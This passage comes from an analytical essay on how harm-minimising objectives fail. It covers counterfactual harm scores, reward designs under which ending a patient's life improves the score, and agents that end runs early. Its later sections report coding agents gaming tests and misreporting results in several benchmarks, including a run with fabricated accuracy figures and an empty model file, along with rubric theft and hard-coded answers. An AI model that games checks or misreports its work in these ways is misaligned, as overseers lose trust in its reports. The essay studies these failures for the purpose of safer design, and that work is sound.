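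An optimizer could heavily exploit a simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Killing a patient who has one day to live would count as a loss of only one day of life, however valuable life is in general. Two systems could both count as harmless if each killed people whom the other would otherwise have killed.

Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by calculating harm along selected causal paths. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they block the effect of Alice's act on Eve, so Alice is responsible for Bob's loss. They don't block it when Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, because Alice's purpose is to stop Eve. The two stories have the same causal structure, so the equations can't determine which calculation to use and a person has to decide. An optimizer given that choice would select the calculation that attributed less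 harm to its own actions.

The other definition, from Beckers and colleagues, can wrongly count someone as having harmed another person. In an example from the same appendix, an officer leaves a drowning soldier in the river, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier, so the officer couldn't have saved him. But a rescue would have worked if we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't shoot, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. This is probably the safer error when restraining an optimizer that might kill people, though it could make the optimizer interfere where it can do no good.

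### A comparison nobody can observe

Nobody can identify the patients a treatment harmed, for the same reason that nobody can identify always-survivors. In a trial where 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients recover, the share who die because of the treatment could be anything from 0% to 20%. Treatments 1 and 2 would produce identical trial results. The same difficulty arises in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), which compares experts' predictions with and without a computer's help. Even under the paper's assumptions, the data sometimes give only a range for the average harm.

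Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to choose a series of actions. Their harm rate is the probability that a person in a given state does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. Their method estimates this rate from past records, subtracts a multiple of it from the reward at each step, and trains the system on the reduced reward. In their opening example, four patients are treated in two stages. Operating on all of them at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but a harm rate of one half. Using medication at the second stage instead lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to one quarter.

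Li and colleagues estimate the harm rate by assuming a value for ρ, the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions. Suppose the chosen action is better by one unit on average, and outcomes under each action follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5, and about 1% if it is 0.9. All three values of ρ fit the same data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

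They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each covering 60 months, with four possible drug combinations.

| Policy | Average outcome (higher is better) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment pattern in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Trained without regard to harm | 6.06 | 27% |
| Trained to avoid harm (nine settings) | 4.90–5.70 | 6.5–13% |

Training the policy to avoid harm cut the harm rate by between half and three-quarters, but lowered the average outcome by 6% to 19%. The estimated harm rate for the policy trained without regard to harm is the same for every assumed ρ, although the formula used implies that a fixed policy's harm rate should usually change with ρ. The results therefore show more about how ρ affects training than about how uncertain the harm rates are.

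The test doesn't show whether the method would discourage killing. Every patient had records for the same 60 months, so no policy could improve its score by ending a life early. This kind of harm rate also counts a death and a slightly worse month as one harm each. Li and colleagues offer a second measure, the harm value, that accounts for the size of the loss, but someone still has to decide how large a loss death is.

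The comparison also depends on whose causal model is used. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's own internal model of cause and effect. This definition is useful for working out what the system expects its actions to do, but it would be unsafe as a score, because a system that wrongly believed its victims were about to die anyway would expect to do them little harm.

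### People who are never born

When a government discourages births in families that carry an inherited disease, it makes no child worse off, because the children who might have been born never exist. We can't compare two versions of a person's life if she exists in only one of them. Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Smart felt that it might be wrong to deprive the unborn of conscious experience, but admitted in a footnote that the metaphysics of this feeling were odd.

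Every simple way of treating the never-born in a harm score has bad results. If the score leaves them out, an optimizer can prevent births without penalty. If it values non-existence at zero and counts every missed happy life as a harm, a couple who stop at two children harm the third they might have had, and the score rewards creating as many people as possible. Many people hold a view in between, that creating a miserable person harms her but not creating a happy one harms nobody. On that view, every birth carries some risk of harm and no birth is ever required, so an optimizer that only minimised harm would prevent all births, emptying the world within about a century without killing anyone.

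Designers can avoid part of this problem by not letting the optimizer make decisions about births and by counting harm to would-be parents. A couple who wanted children and were secretly sterilised are worse off, and the comparison can include them. Counting that harm works less well if the optimizer changes what people want. If it persuaded a generation not to want children, couples might truthfully report that they were content.

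## Reward functions under which ending a life pays

Every patient's record in the synthetic HIV data happened to have a fixed length, a safeguard that most uses of reinforcement learning lack. In those uses, the system's actions affect when a record stops, and a score that adds up harm can improve when the record stops sooner.

### What comes after the end

In reinforcement learning, a system observes the situation at each time step, acts, and receives a number called the reward, which is negative if something bad has happened. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. Most systems also discount the future by multiplying a reward t steps away by g^t, where the discount factor g is slightly below 1. If g is 0.99, a harm 100 steps away counts 37% as much as the same harm now, and a harm 459 steps away counts 1% as much.

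Many tasks have terminal states, such as a robot having fallen over or a patient having left hospital, alive or dead, after which the system collects no further reward or penalty. Programmers usually give everything after that point a value of zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) explains that this makes the system overvalue endings if ordinary rewards are all negative, because zero is better than anything it could earn by carrying on, and undervalue them if ordinary rewards are all positive.

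Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to its own certain death. If they are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that a scale of 0 to 1 becomes −1 to 0, turns the first agent into the second. Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't affect which plan is best, because every plan's total changes by the same amount. Here it does, because the constant is added more times in a plan that keeps the agent alive longer.

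Under a harm score, the life that ends can belong to someone other than the system. Suppose a system looks after 1,000 people and receives a penalty for each harm to any of them. When one woman dies, only her part of the score reaches a terminal state, so the system receives no further penalties for harm to her and continues to look after the other 999.

### How large a death penalty must be

The obvious repair is to charge the system for each death. Suppose each step of a person's life costs h in expected harm and her death costs D, once. Killing her now costs D. If she lives for n more steps and then dies, the discounted cost is

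h(1 − g^n)/(1 − g) + g^n × D

where the first part is the sum h + gh + g²h and so on, up to n terms. Keeping her alive is cheaper if this is less than D, which simplifies to D > h/(1 − g). The number of steps cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether she would otherwise live for two more steps or for ever. If h is 1 and g is 0.99, the death penalty must exceed 100.

| Death penalty | Cost if she dies now | Cost if she dies after 100 steps | Cost if she never dies |
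|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 82 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 150 | 118 | 100 |

The threshold rises with a person's risk, so a penalty that protects healthy people may not protect sick ones. In the group of 100 frail and 900 robust people, with yearly steps and the same discount factor, the penalty must exceed 10 to protect a robust person (0.1 harms a year) and 200 to protect a frail one (2 harms a year). With a penalty of 50 per death, a system would gain by killing frail people but not robust ones.

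Delaying the death raises the threshold further. Suppose a drug relieves all of a patient's harm for 100 steps and then kills her, and without it she would live indefinitely with a harm of 1 per step. The discounted penalty for her death is only 0.37 × D, so D must exceed 273. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived the same correction for robots whose mistakes lead to an unavoidable crash some steps later. They used their formula to set the penalty for simulated robots that must not fall over, and their method had fewer safety violations than several others at a similar level of performance.

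A designer who thinks that a harm in ten years matters as much as a harm today will want g close to 1. At 0.999 the required penalty is 1,000 when h is 1, and it grows without limit as g approaches 1. Without discounting, if the person will die after n steps anyway, the total penalty is nh + D for waiting and D for killing her now. Because both totals include D, no finite D makes waiting the better choice. With discounting, a large enough D prevents the killing only because a later death counts for less.

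A fixed observation period helps protect some people. If a system loses 1 point for each day a patient is alive during a 30-day period, without discounting, then a penalty of more than 30 points for a death protects everyone who would outlive the period, but not a patient who would die on day 20, because the system would incur that penalty either way.

Published guarantees that a finite penalty will keep an agent out of unsafe states depend on the run being able to end in some other way. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example without discounting, in which each move earns a reward of −1. The run ends when the agent reaches either the goal, which is two moves away, or an unsafe state, which is one move away. Without an extra penalty, the best policy is to enter the unsafe state. A penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice, but the penalty must be larger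 if the last move towards the goal often fails, because the agent then needs more moves on average. Recovery can end the negative rewards for some patients, but if an illness is permanent, only death ends them.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that when future rewards are discounted, there is always a finite penalty for failure that makes the best policy safe, and that any larger penalty does the same. Their proof covers situations from which the system can avoid failure forever. Everyone eventually dies, so if failure means a person's death, no such situation exists, and the minimum penalty has to be worked out by comparing earlier deaths with later ones. But Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make a system explore poorly, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that they slow down learning.

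### Paying for each step of life

The other repair is to credit the system for every step that a person lives. If the credit is larger than the greatest harm anyone can suffer in one step, every step of every life adds to the score, so ending a life early always lowers it. This holds with or without discounting, no matter when the person would otherwise have died. Giving continued life a value is also necessary to make an empty world score badly.

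A smaller credit of b per step gives partial protection by reducing the required death penalty to (h − b)/(1 − g). If h is 1, b is 0.9 and g is 0.99, the required penalty is 10, compared with 100 without the credit. Without discounting, a death penalty still fails to protect anyone who will die anyway and whose harm per step exceeds the credit.

The full credit can reward prolonging suffering. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 10 units a day, so the designer sets the credit at 11 points a day. Ten more days of life in the worst possible suffering then add 10 points to the score, whether or not the patient wants them. Relieving someone else of one unit of harm a day for nine days adds only 9, so a system that had to choose would prolong the patient's suffering. If the designer lowers the credit to avoid this, some lives get a negative score, which brings back the earlier difficulty about states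 worse than death.

Discharge is also a terminal state, so a system rewarded for every hour a patient is alive in intensive care loses future reward when the patient recovers and leaves. Many medical systems therefore reward the final outcome instead, typically with +100 for leaving intensive care alive and −100 for dying there, according to Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) in *MEDR*. *MEDR* describes the danger of a "Pyrrhic victory", in which a system secures survival through aggressive treatment. Its reward function includes a penalty for treatment intensity and, to discourage needlessly long stays, a term that declines over time.

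Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, proposes maximising the probability that a patient survives intensive care. The score is 1 for release and 0 for death, with nothing in between, so an earlier death can't improve it. The score doesn't include pain or anything that happens after release. Nanayakkara acknowledges that survivors leave in very different states of health and often have a shorter life expectancy. The study's data on 18,472 patients with sepsis left out those who died in hospital after leaving intensive care, even though release was a poor measure of success for them.

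People disagree about how long a system should be penalized for its patients' deaths. Xu and colleagues count deaths only up to discharge from intensive care, because a system penalized for a death 60 days later may learn to avoid discharging people. That is a reasonable concern about blame, but a system that isn't penalized for deaths after discharge can improve its score by sending dying patients to another ward.

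### Agents that end their runs early

Experiments with simulated robots show that learning algorithms respond to these conventions about endings. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined several ways of turning the discriminator's output into a reward, all of which gave the terminal state a reward of zero.

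One common formula gives only negative rewards, and agents that use it fail in tasks where they need to keep going. Another can give rewards of either sign, but they are mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Agents trained on it often end a run early to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert.

A third formula gives only positive rewards, which produces the opposite fault: agents move in loops to keep collecting rewards instead of finishing the task. To test how much of an agent's apparent skill came from this bias, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that a simulated hopping robot got the same reward at every step whatever it did. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score. It had no information about the expert, but it learned to stay up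 because falling over would have ended the rewards.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the terminal state from the way experts end their runs. If that reward is r per step and the discount factor is g, everything after the end is worth g × r/(1 − g), or 99r when g is 0.99. A robot arm quickly learned tasks from 600 human demonstrations with this remedy, but failed completely with the positive reward formula and no remedy. They found that calculating the value after the end directly from the formula was much less stable than learning it step by step, but *LS-IQ* (2023) later used a direct formula of this kind. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) changes the reward function instead, and reports better results than earlier methods on tasks with one or several terminal states.

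Marking an event as an ending can change behaviour even if the event carries no penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could press an emergency stop. When the programmers treated the stop as a terminal state, the agent learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed, although the reward used for this training was always zero. The remedy was to treat the stop as censoring rather than as a death, by ending the run but keeping an estimate of what the next state would have been worth.

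Discounting creates another exploit because a penalty counts for less the later it comes. The walking robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) received its main reward for being at a target when the run ended. It also received small penalties along the way, which were larger while it walked. It learned to stand still until the last moment and then sprint. In another version, it threw itself at the target just before time ran out, which would have wrecked a real robot.

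Designers also end runs early to discourage unsafe behavior. The animated characters in *DeepMimic* (2018) get no reward for the rest of a run once they fall, and *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends a run as soon as the agent breaks a safety constraint. This deters the agent only if it expects positive rewards from carrying on. Too much deterrence can keep the agent from attempting the task. On stepping stones and balance beams, the robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, and never crossed until its designers added a bonus for keeping up speed.

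All these agents ended or prolonged their own runs, and none of them harmed a person. They are good evidence that agents can learn through ordinary training, without being shown how, to avoid further penalties without achieving a good result. They provide little evidence about how easily a system could find ways to kill patients, or whether other parts of its training would stop it.

### Limits on total cost

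Some designers leave harm out of the reward and instead have the system maximise its reward while keeping the expected total harm of a run within a limit. A patient's death can also keep the total within that limit. Suppose the limit is 25 units, and a patient suffers one unit of harm a day and would live for 40 days. Her treatment would exceed the limit unless she died by day 25.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) says this kind of limit suits things like energy use, but considers a limit on the expected cost of every step indispensable for avoiding accidents. A per-step limit doesn't remove the problem, because a patient who dies before her worst day never reaches the step that would have exceeded the limit.

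Adding a cost for death helps, but both limits apply to expected costs, so they still permit some chance of death. If a death has a cost of 1,000 and there is no other harm, a total limit of 25 permits a 2.5% chance of death. A limit of 1 per day permits a 0.1% chance every day, or about 31% over a year.

Systems can also exceed the limits they are given. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ended the run. They compared their own method, which estimates the necessary penalty during training, with two methods that limit total cost. Even with that limit set to zero, robots trained with those two methods often broke the safety constraints.

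### Pain relief in intensive care

The closest study to a real medical case is *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026). It used the hospital records of 47,144 intensive care stays by 30,087 adults to train systems that recommend hourly doses of opioids, the sedative propofol, and two other kinds of sedative. The systems learned only from what doctors had already done, which is called offline reinforcement learning, and no patient received a dose from them.

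Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies. The first received a penalty each hour for the patient's reported pain, divided by the number of hours in the stay, so the penalties for a whole stay summed to the average pain. The second received the same penalties, plus one ten times the largest possible penalty for pain if the patient died during the stay or within 30 days of discharge. Both policies also lost points in training for departing from the doses doctors had given.

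Romero-Hernández and Camara tested the policies on the fifth of stays they had kept out of training. They measured how closely the doctors' doses agreed with each policy's recommendations, then compared that agreement with outcomes using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy went with more deaths (0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy went with fewer (−0.316). Closer agreement with either policy went with less pain, more strongly for the joint policy.

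The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. As the number and severity of those illnesses rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol, while the joint policy did the reverse. Neither policy had the patients' diagnoses, so both must have picked up signs of illness from the hourly measurements. Both used a summary of the patient's history that a separate network had built partly to predict death. The pain-only policy therefore had information about who was likely to die, but it was not rewarded for keeping them alive.

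These results do not show that a system learned to kill. Doctors may have given opioids in the pattern the pain-only policy favours because a patient was already very ill or dying. That policy would then match most closely the care given to people who were going to die anyway, even if the drugs had no effect on survival. The joint policy's better result has the same weakness. It learned to favour the doses survivors had received, so it would tend to match the care given to other survivors whether or not those doses had saved them. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary and the effects modest, and they describe the correlations as associations, not causes.

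The pain-only reward also gives less incentive to kill than a running total of pain would. Because it divides by the length of the stay, steady pain counts the same over one day as over ten, before discounting. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a ten-day stay scores better, with a penalty of 0.38 compared with 0.89 for one day. A death could still improve the score by ending a stay before the pain got worse, as with any average over a single patient's time alive, but a death after discharge has no effect on it. For the most part, the pain-only policy took no account of death, which is still dangerous in a system that doses opioids.

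Discounting weakens the second policy's protection as well. In the first hour of a 20-day stay, the discounted penalty for a death at the end is about 0.08, compared with 0.21 for constant maximum pain. The tenfold weight on death therefore outweighs pain in short stays and near the end of long ones, but not at the start of long ones.

A controlled trial could settle whether the recommended doses cause deaths, but running one on the current pain-only policy would be unethical. Romero-Hernández and Camara plan a more realistic next step, which is to make better statistical estimates of the effects other doses would have had.

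### A theorem about fixed objectives

Each repair so far has removed one bad solution and left or created another. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to rule out every catastrophic solution a very capable system could find. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only the outcome, regardless of how the system brought it about. The designer's true preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The system has no access to these values and maximises a stand-in objective, with complete information about how its environment works.

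They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that acts without any information will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective will do everything it can to rearrange the world, and people are unlikely to survive. A result is catastrophic if it scores below a chosen threshold between these two outcomes.

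The theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's preferences, in bits, that a safe objective must contain:

(1/p) × [V log(V/v) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here V is the safety threshold and v is the score from maximising an arbitrary objective, with bad outcomes counted as zero. The logarithms are to base 2. For each outcome, a capable system aiming for it has some chance of success, averaged over the environments it might be in. The term p is the highest of these averages.

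If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. A safe objective then needs at least 2,300 bits if p is one in a thousand, and at least 2.3 billion bits if p is one in a billion. We divide by p because the objective has to identify a long list of good outcomes, since any one of them may be impossible in the world as it is.

The proof needs three conditions. The designer must fix the objective in advance, using no information about the environment beyond what the preferences contain. An outcome's value must be unrelated to whether it is attainable. The values of different outcomes must be statistically independent and drawn from the same distribution.

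The last condition is hard to accept as a description of human preferences. It implies that a system that learns how terrible it would be for everyone to die learns nothing about a world in which everyone dies and one more tree is standing. Real preferences have patterns, so a short statement can rule out an enormous number of outcomes at once, and the true requirement could be far smaller than the formula implies. The theorem is proved for preferences without patterns, so it applies to human preferences only by analogy.

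If the conditions held, repairing an objective term by term would be hopeless. A penalty for a death, a credit per day or a charge for long stays is one number, which a computer typically stores in 64 bits. With p at one in a thousand, the designer would need at least 37 such numbers, and with p at one in a billion, more than 36 million. If preferences do have patterns, a single term can achieve much more. A credit that exceeds the worst possible harm removes the gain from every early death, including deaths caused by methods nobody has thought of. But the best remaining policy may still be unacceptable, because with that credit it may be to keep people alive in agony.

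A second theorem in the same work supports restraining the system, by keeping it close to a harmless starting policy, instead of perfecting its objective. However few bits the designer can convey, some combination of objective and restraint will do better than acting in ignorance, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The intensive care policies were restrained in a similar way, since they lost points for departing from what doctors did. The theorem proves that a suitable degree of restraint exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

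Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective while the system is in use, so that people can correct it after seeing what the system does. Their first theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes an objective fixed at the start. They leave open how far their results apply to the many systems that stop learning before release, because these may no longer be maximising any objective.

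## Missing cases in software tests and AI evaluations

Even a simple program can exploit an objective that an empty result satisfies. The statement "every item in this list is in order" is true of a list with no items, because no item is out of order. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Likewise, "no patient on this ward fell last night" is true of an empty ward. The harm rate for an empty ward is 0/0, so a programmer has to decide how to score it, but a statement about every patient is true without any such decision.

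### Programs that passed by producing nothing

The software GenProg repairs faulty programs by a process modelled on evolution. It makes random variants of a program, scores each by the number of tests it passes, and makes new variants from the best ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg's solution was a program that always returned an empty list.

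In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a variant's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly got perfect scores. One variant had deleted the text files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that variant and all the others. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

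These are anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues picked from 90 submissions, so they don't show how often this happens. In each case, the researchers solved the problem by changing the score or banning the behaviour.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, looked for the same fault in their own catalogue of AI agent tasks, where an automatic check decides whether the agent has finished. They found 47 checks that could pass because there was nothing to check, all in code that had passed review and shipped. One task was to repair an accounts ledger that didn't balance. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category, and an empty ledger meets both conditions. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but no check enforced this.

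Another of their checks was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched documents only for the series of law reports in its reference file, so it missed made-up cases from any other series. The check found no invalid citations and passed the document. A hospital would make the same mistake if its incident form listed only the kinds of injury it already knew about.

The 47 faulty checks come from one team's code, so they aren't a rate for the whole industry. Reviewers understandably missed them. In the ledger check, for example, each line is correct, since debits should equal credits, and the fault becomes apparent only when someone considers an empty ledger.

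### How often coding agents remove tests

Coding agents are language models that write, run and revise software with little supervision. Their work usually counts as successful if it passes tests, so an agent can score well by deleting or weakening a test instead of fixing the program. It can also cheat without changing the tests, for example by writing the expected answers into the program (hard-coding).

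Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* (2025) to measure both kinds of cheating. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, then told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have broken the rules. On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

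When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory project tasks, they modified the tests more than 79% of the time, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. These figures don't separate deleting a test from rewriting its expected answer, and rewriting the answer is closer to falsifying a record than to removing a case. The tasks were also impossible to pass honestly, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

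In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) counted deletions of test files separately. They gave three commercial agents 145 clearly stated programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. On one problem, Google's Gemini CLI changed a test file before testing, which the other two agents never did. Gemini CLI also deleted the test files on 3.4% of the problems, but only after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it had probably learned in training to tidy up its own test files. Nine other problems had tests that rejected valid answers. Each agent hard-coded answers to between two and four of these, but none edited or deleted any tests.

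*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks and found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. The most common types were faking or skipping steps (31%) and finding leaked answers (24%). Two other categories were tampering with the scoring and trying to avoid being scored by crashing the grader or using up the time limit. In one run, an agent that had to train a model and report its accuracy made up the figures and submitted an empty file as the model. The automatic check passed it because it only tested whether the file existed.

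*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests that combined the same features. On 30 large programming tasks, the 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers. But the gap doesn't measure removal, and it doesn't measure only cheating. An agent that doesn't cheat will also do worse on the hidden tests if the parts of its program don't work together, which may be why weaker models had larger gaps.

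On this evidence, coding agents cheat fairly often but rarely remove tests when an honest solution is available. Most of the 2026 cases that Rogero collects also involve searching for hidden answers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, tried some kind of reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric.

### Checking that a requirement was exercised

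Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. Researchers have worked on empty successes in this field for decades, and one of their remedies is vacuity detection, which checks whether a requirement made any difference.

Suppose a hospital's alarm system must ensure that every call from a patient's bed leads to a visit from a nurse. If a wiring fault stops all calls from reaching the system, it still meets the requirement, because there are no calls. A vacuity check replaces part of the requirement with something absurd, such as every call leading to an earthquake, and tests it again. If the system also meets the absurd version, no call ever got through, and the original pass didn't show that calls lead to visits. Ben-David and Kupferman write in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that most vacuity algorithms make changes of this general kind.

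Ben-David and Kupferman also note that users find some vacuity warnings very informative and others meaningless. The rule "if the reactor overheats, it shuts down" holds vacuously for a reactor that can't overheat, which is a good outcome. A rule about mining accidents likewise holds vacuously once a dangerous mine is closed. A vacuity warning gives an auditor reason to find out why there were no cases, but the auditor needs other evidence to do so.

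A more serious weakness is that vacuity detection catches only an empty list, so a single case can satisfy it. If a clinic turned away 99 of its 100 frail patients, a requirement about frail patients would still apply to the one who remained, and the check would miss the selective removal.

The other remedy comes from synthesis, in which a tool builds a system from its specification. The specification often has the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the system must achieve its goals". This statement is also true when the assumption is false, so a system can satisfy the specification by making the assumption false.

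*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a synthesis tool meeting a specification by making its assumption false. Two robots share a maze of six cells. The first must keep visiting two of the corners, on the assumption that the second will keep visiting the other two and so never block the middle for good. The tool had the first robot park forever in a corner the second needed. The second could then no longer visit both of its corners, so the first had met its specification without going back to either of its own. A clinic could similarly satisfy "patients who keep their appointments come to no harm" by making appointments impossible to keep.

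Majumdar and colleagues also require that the second robot always has some way left to reach its corners. With their algorithm, the first robot waits for the second to pass and then takes its turn. The extra requirement doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder to compute. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a similar idea, in which the system never prevents its surroundings from meeting the assumptions. One way to guarantee this is to assume only things the surroundings can achieve no matter what the system does.

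These methods need a complete model of what everyone can do, which is feasible for a six-cell maze but not for a hospital. Majumdar's requirement protects only the possibility of staying, so a clinic could meet it while making frail patients wait for hours. An auditor also can't verify it from records of what happened, because it concerns what else could have happened. If no frail patients came last month, the attendance list won't show whether the clinic would have let them in.

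### Refusals, timeouts and discarded runs

An AI evaluation can lose cases when the system refuses a question, runs out of time or ends a conversation early, or when the evaluator discards runs that seem faulty. Each of these can change the harm rate.

Suppose an evaluator asks a medical chatbot 1,000 questions. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 30% of the 100 difficult questions and 1% of the 900 easy ones, so 39 answers are harmful.

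| What happens | Harmful answers | Per answer given | Per question asked | Missing answers counted as harmful | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers everything | 39 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 961 |
| It refuses all the difficult questions | 9 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 10.9% | 891 |
| Half the difficult questions, chosen at random, time out or are discarded | 24 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 926 |
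| It ends the 30 difficult conversations that were heading for harm | 9 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 961 |
| It improves, halving harm on difficult questions | 24 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 976 |

The harm rate per question asked is 2.4% whether the chatbot improves or half the difficult questions are missing. The chatbot looks safer if it refuses all the difficult questions than if it improves. Ending conversations early has much the same effect as simulated robots ending their runs to avoid further penalties.

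A refusal can still be the right response. If someone asks how to poison a relative, refusing protects the relative. But a parent who asks about a feverish child's medicine and is refused may find a worse answer elsewhere. The two refusals look the same in the records unless the evaluator has decided beforehand which questions the chatbot should refuse.

Even then, a system can earn credit for refusing without understanding why. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and an agent passes them by leaving the records as they were. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. It passes only 6% of the retail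 tasks, because fewer of them are impossible. An agent should have to cite the rule that forbids the change before it gets credit.

Discarding runs can affect a result even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, so the result depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

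| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

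METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This is the strict choice when measuring how useful a model is, but it gives the most reassuring result when measuring how dangerous the model's abilities might be. Harm evaluations can have a similar problem because software often records a crash or refusal as zero, which is the worst score in a test of ability but the best in a count of harmful acts.

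### Users who stop using the service

A company that retrains a system on its current users can unintentionally lose cases. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service, such as speech recognition, that works better for some groups than for others. In each round, new users join, and existing users are more likely to leave if the system makes more errors for their group. The company then retrains the system to minimise the average error among its current users.

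In one simulation, two groups each started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more per round. The system was about equally accurate for both at first. Then chance left one group slightly smaller, so retraining favoured the other, and more people in the smaller group left. After 500 rounds, the system was getting almost no data from that group and making many errors for the few who remained.

The average error can fall while this happens. Suppose each group gains 1,000 users per round, and the share who leave equals the group's error rate. Each group's size then settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate, where departures match arrivals. If both groups have a 10% error rate, each settles at 10,000 users and the average error is 10%. If retraining changes the rates to 5% and 50%, the groups settle at 20,000 and 2,000 users, and the average error is 9.1%. The company has more users and a lower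 average error, but its service now fails one group half the time. Weighting the two groups equally would give an average error of 27.5%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also show that a perfectly fair start may not last. Suppose half the users want a setting of −1 and half want +1, and the company chooses 0, which leaves both groups equally dissatisfied. If users are sensitive enough to errors, the slightest imbalance between the groups will move the setting towards the larger group's preference and drive out the smaller group, until the setting suits only the larger one.

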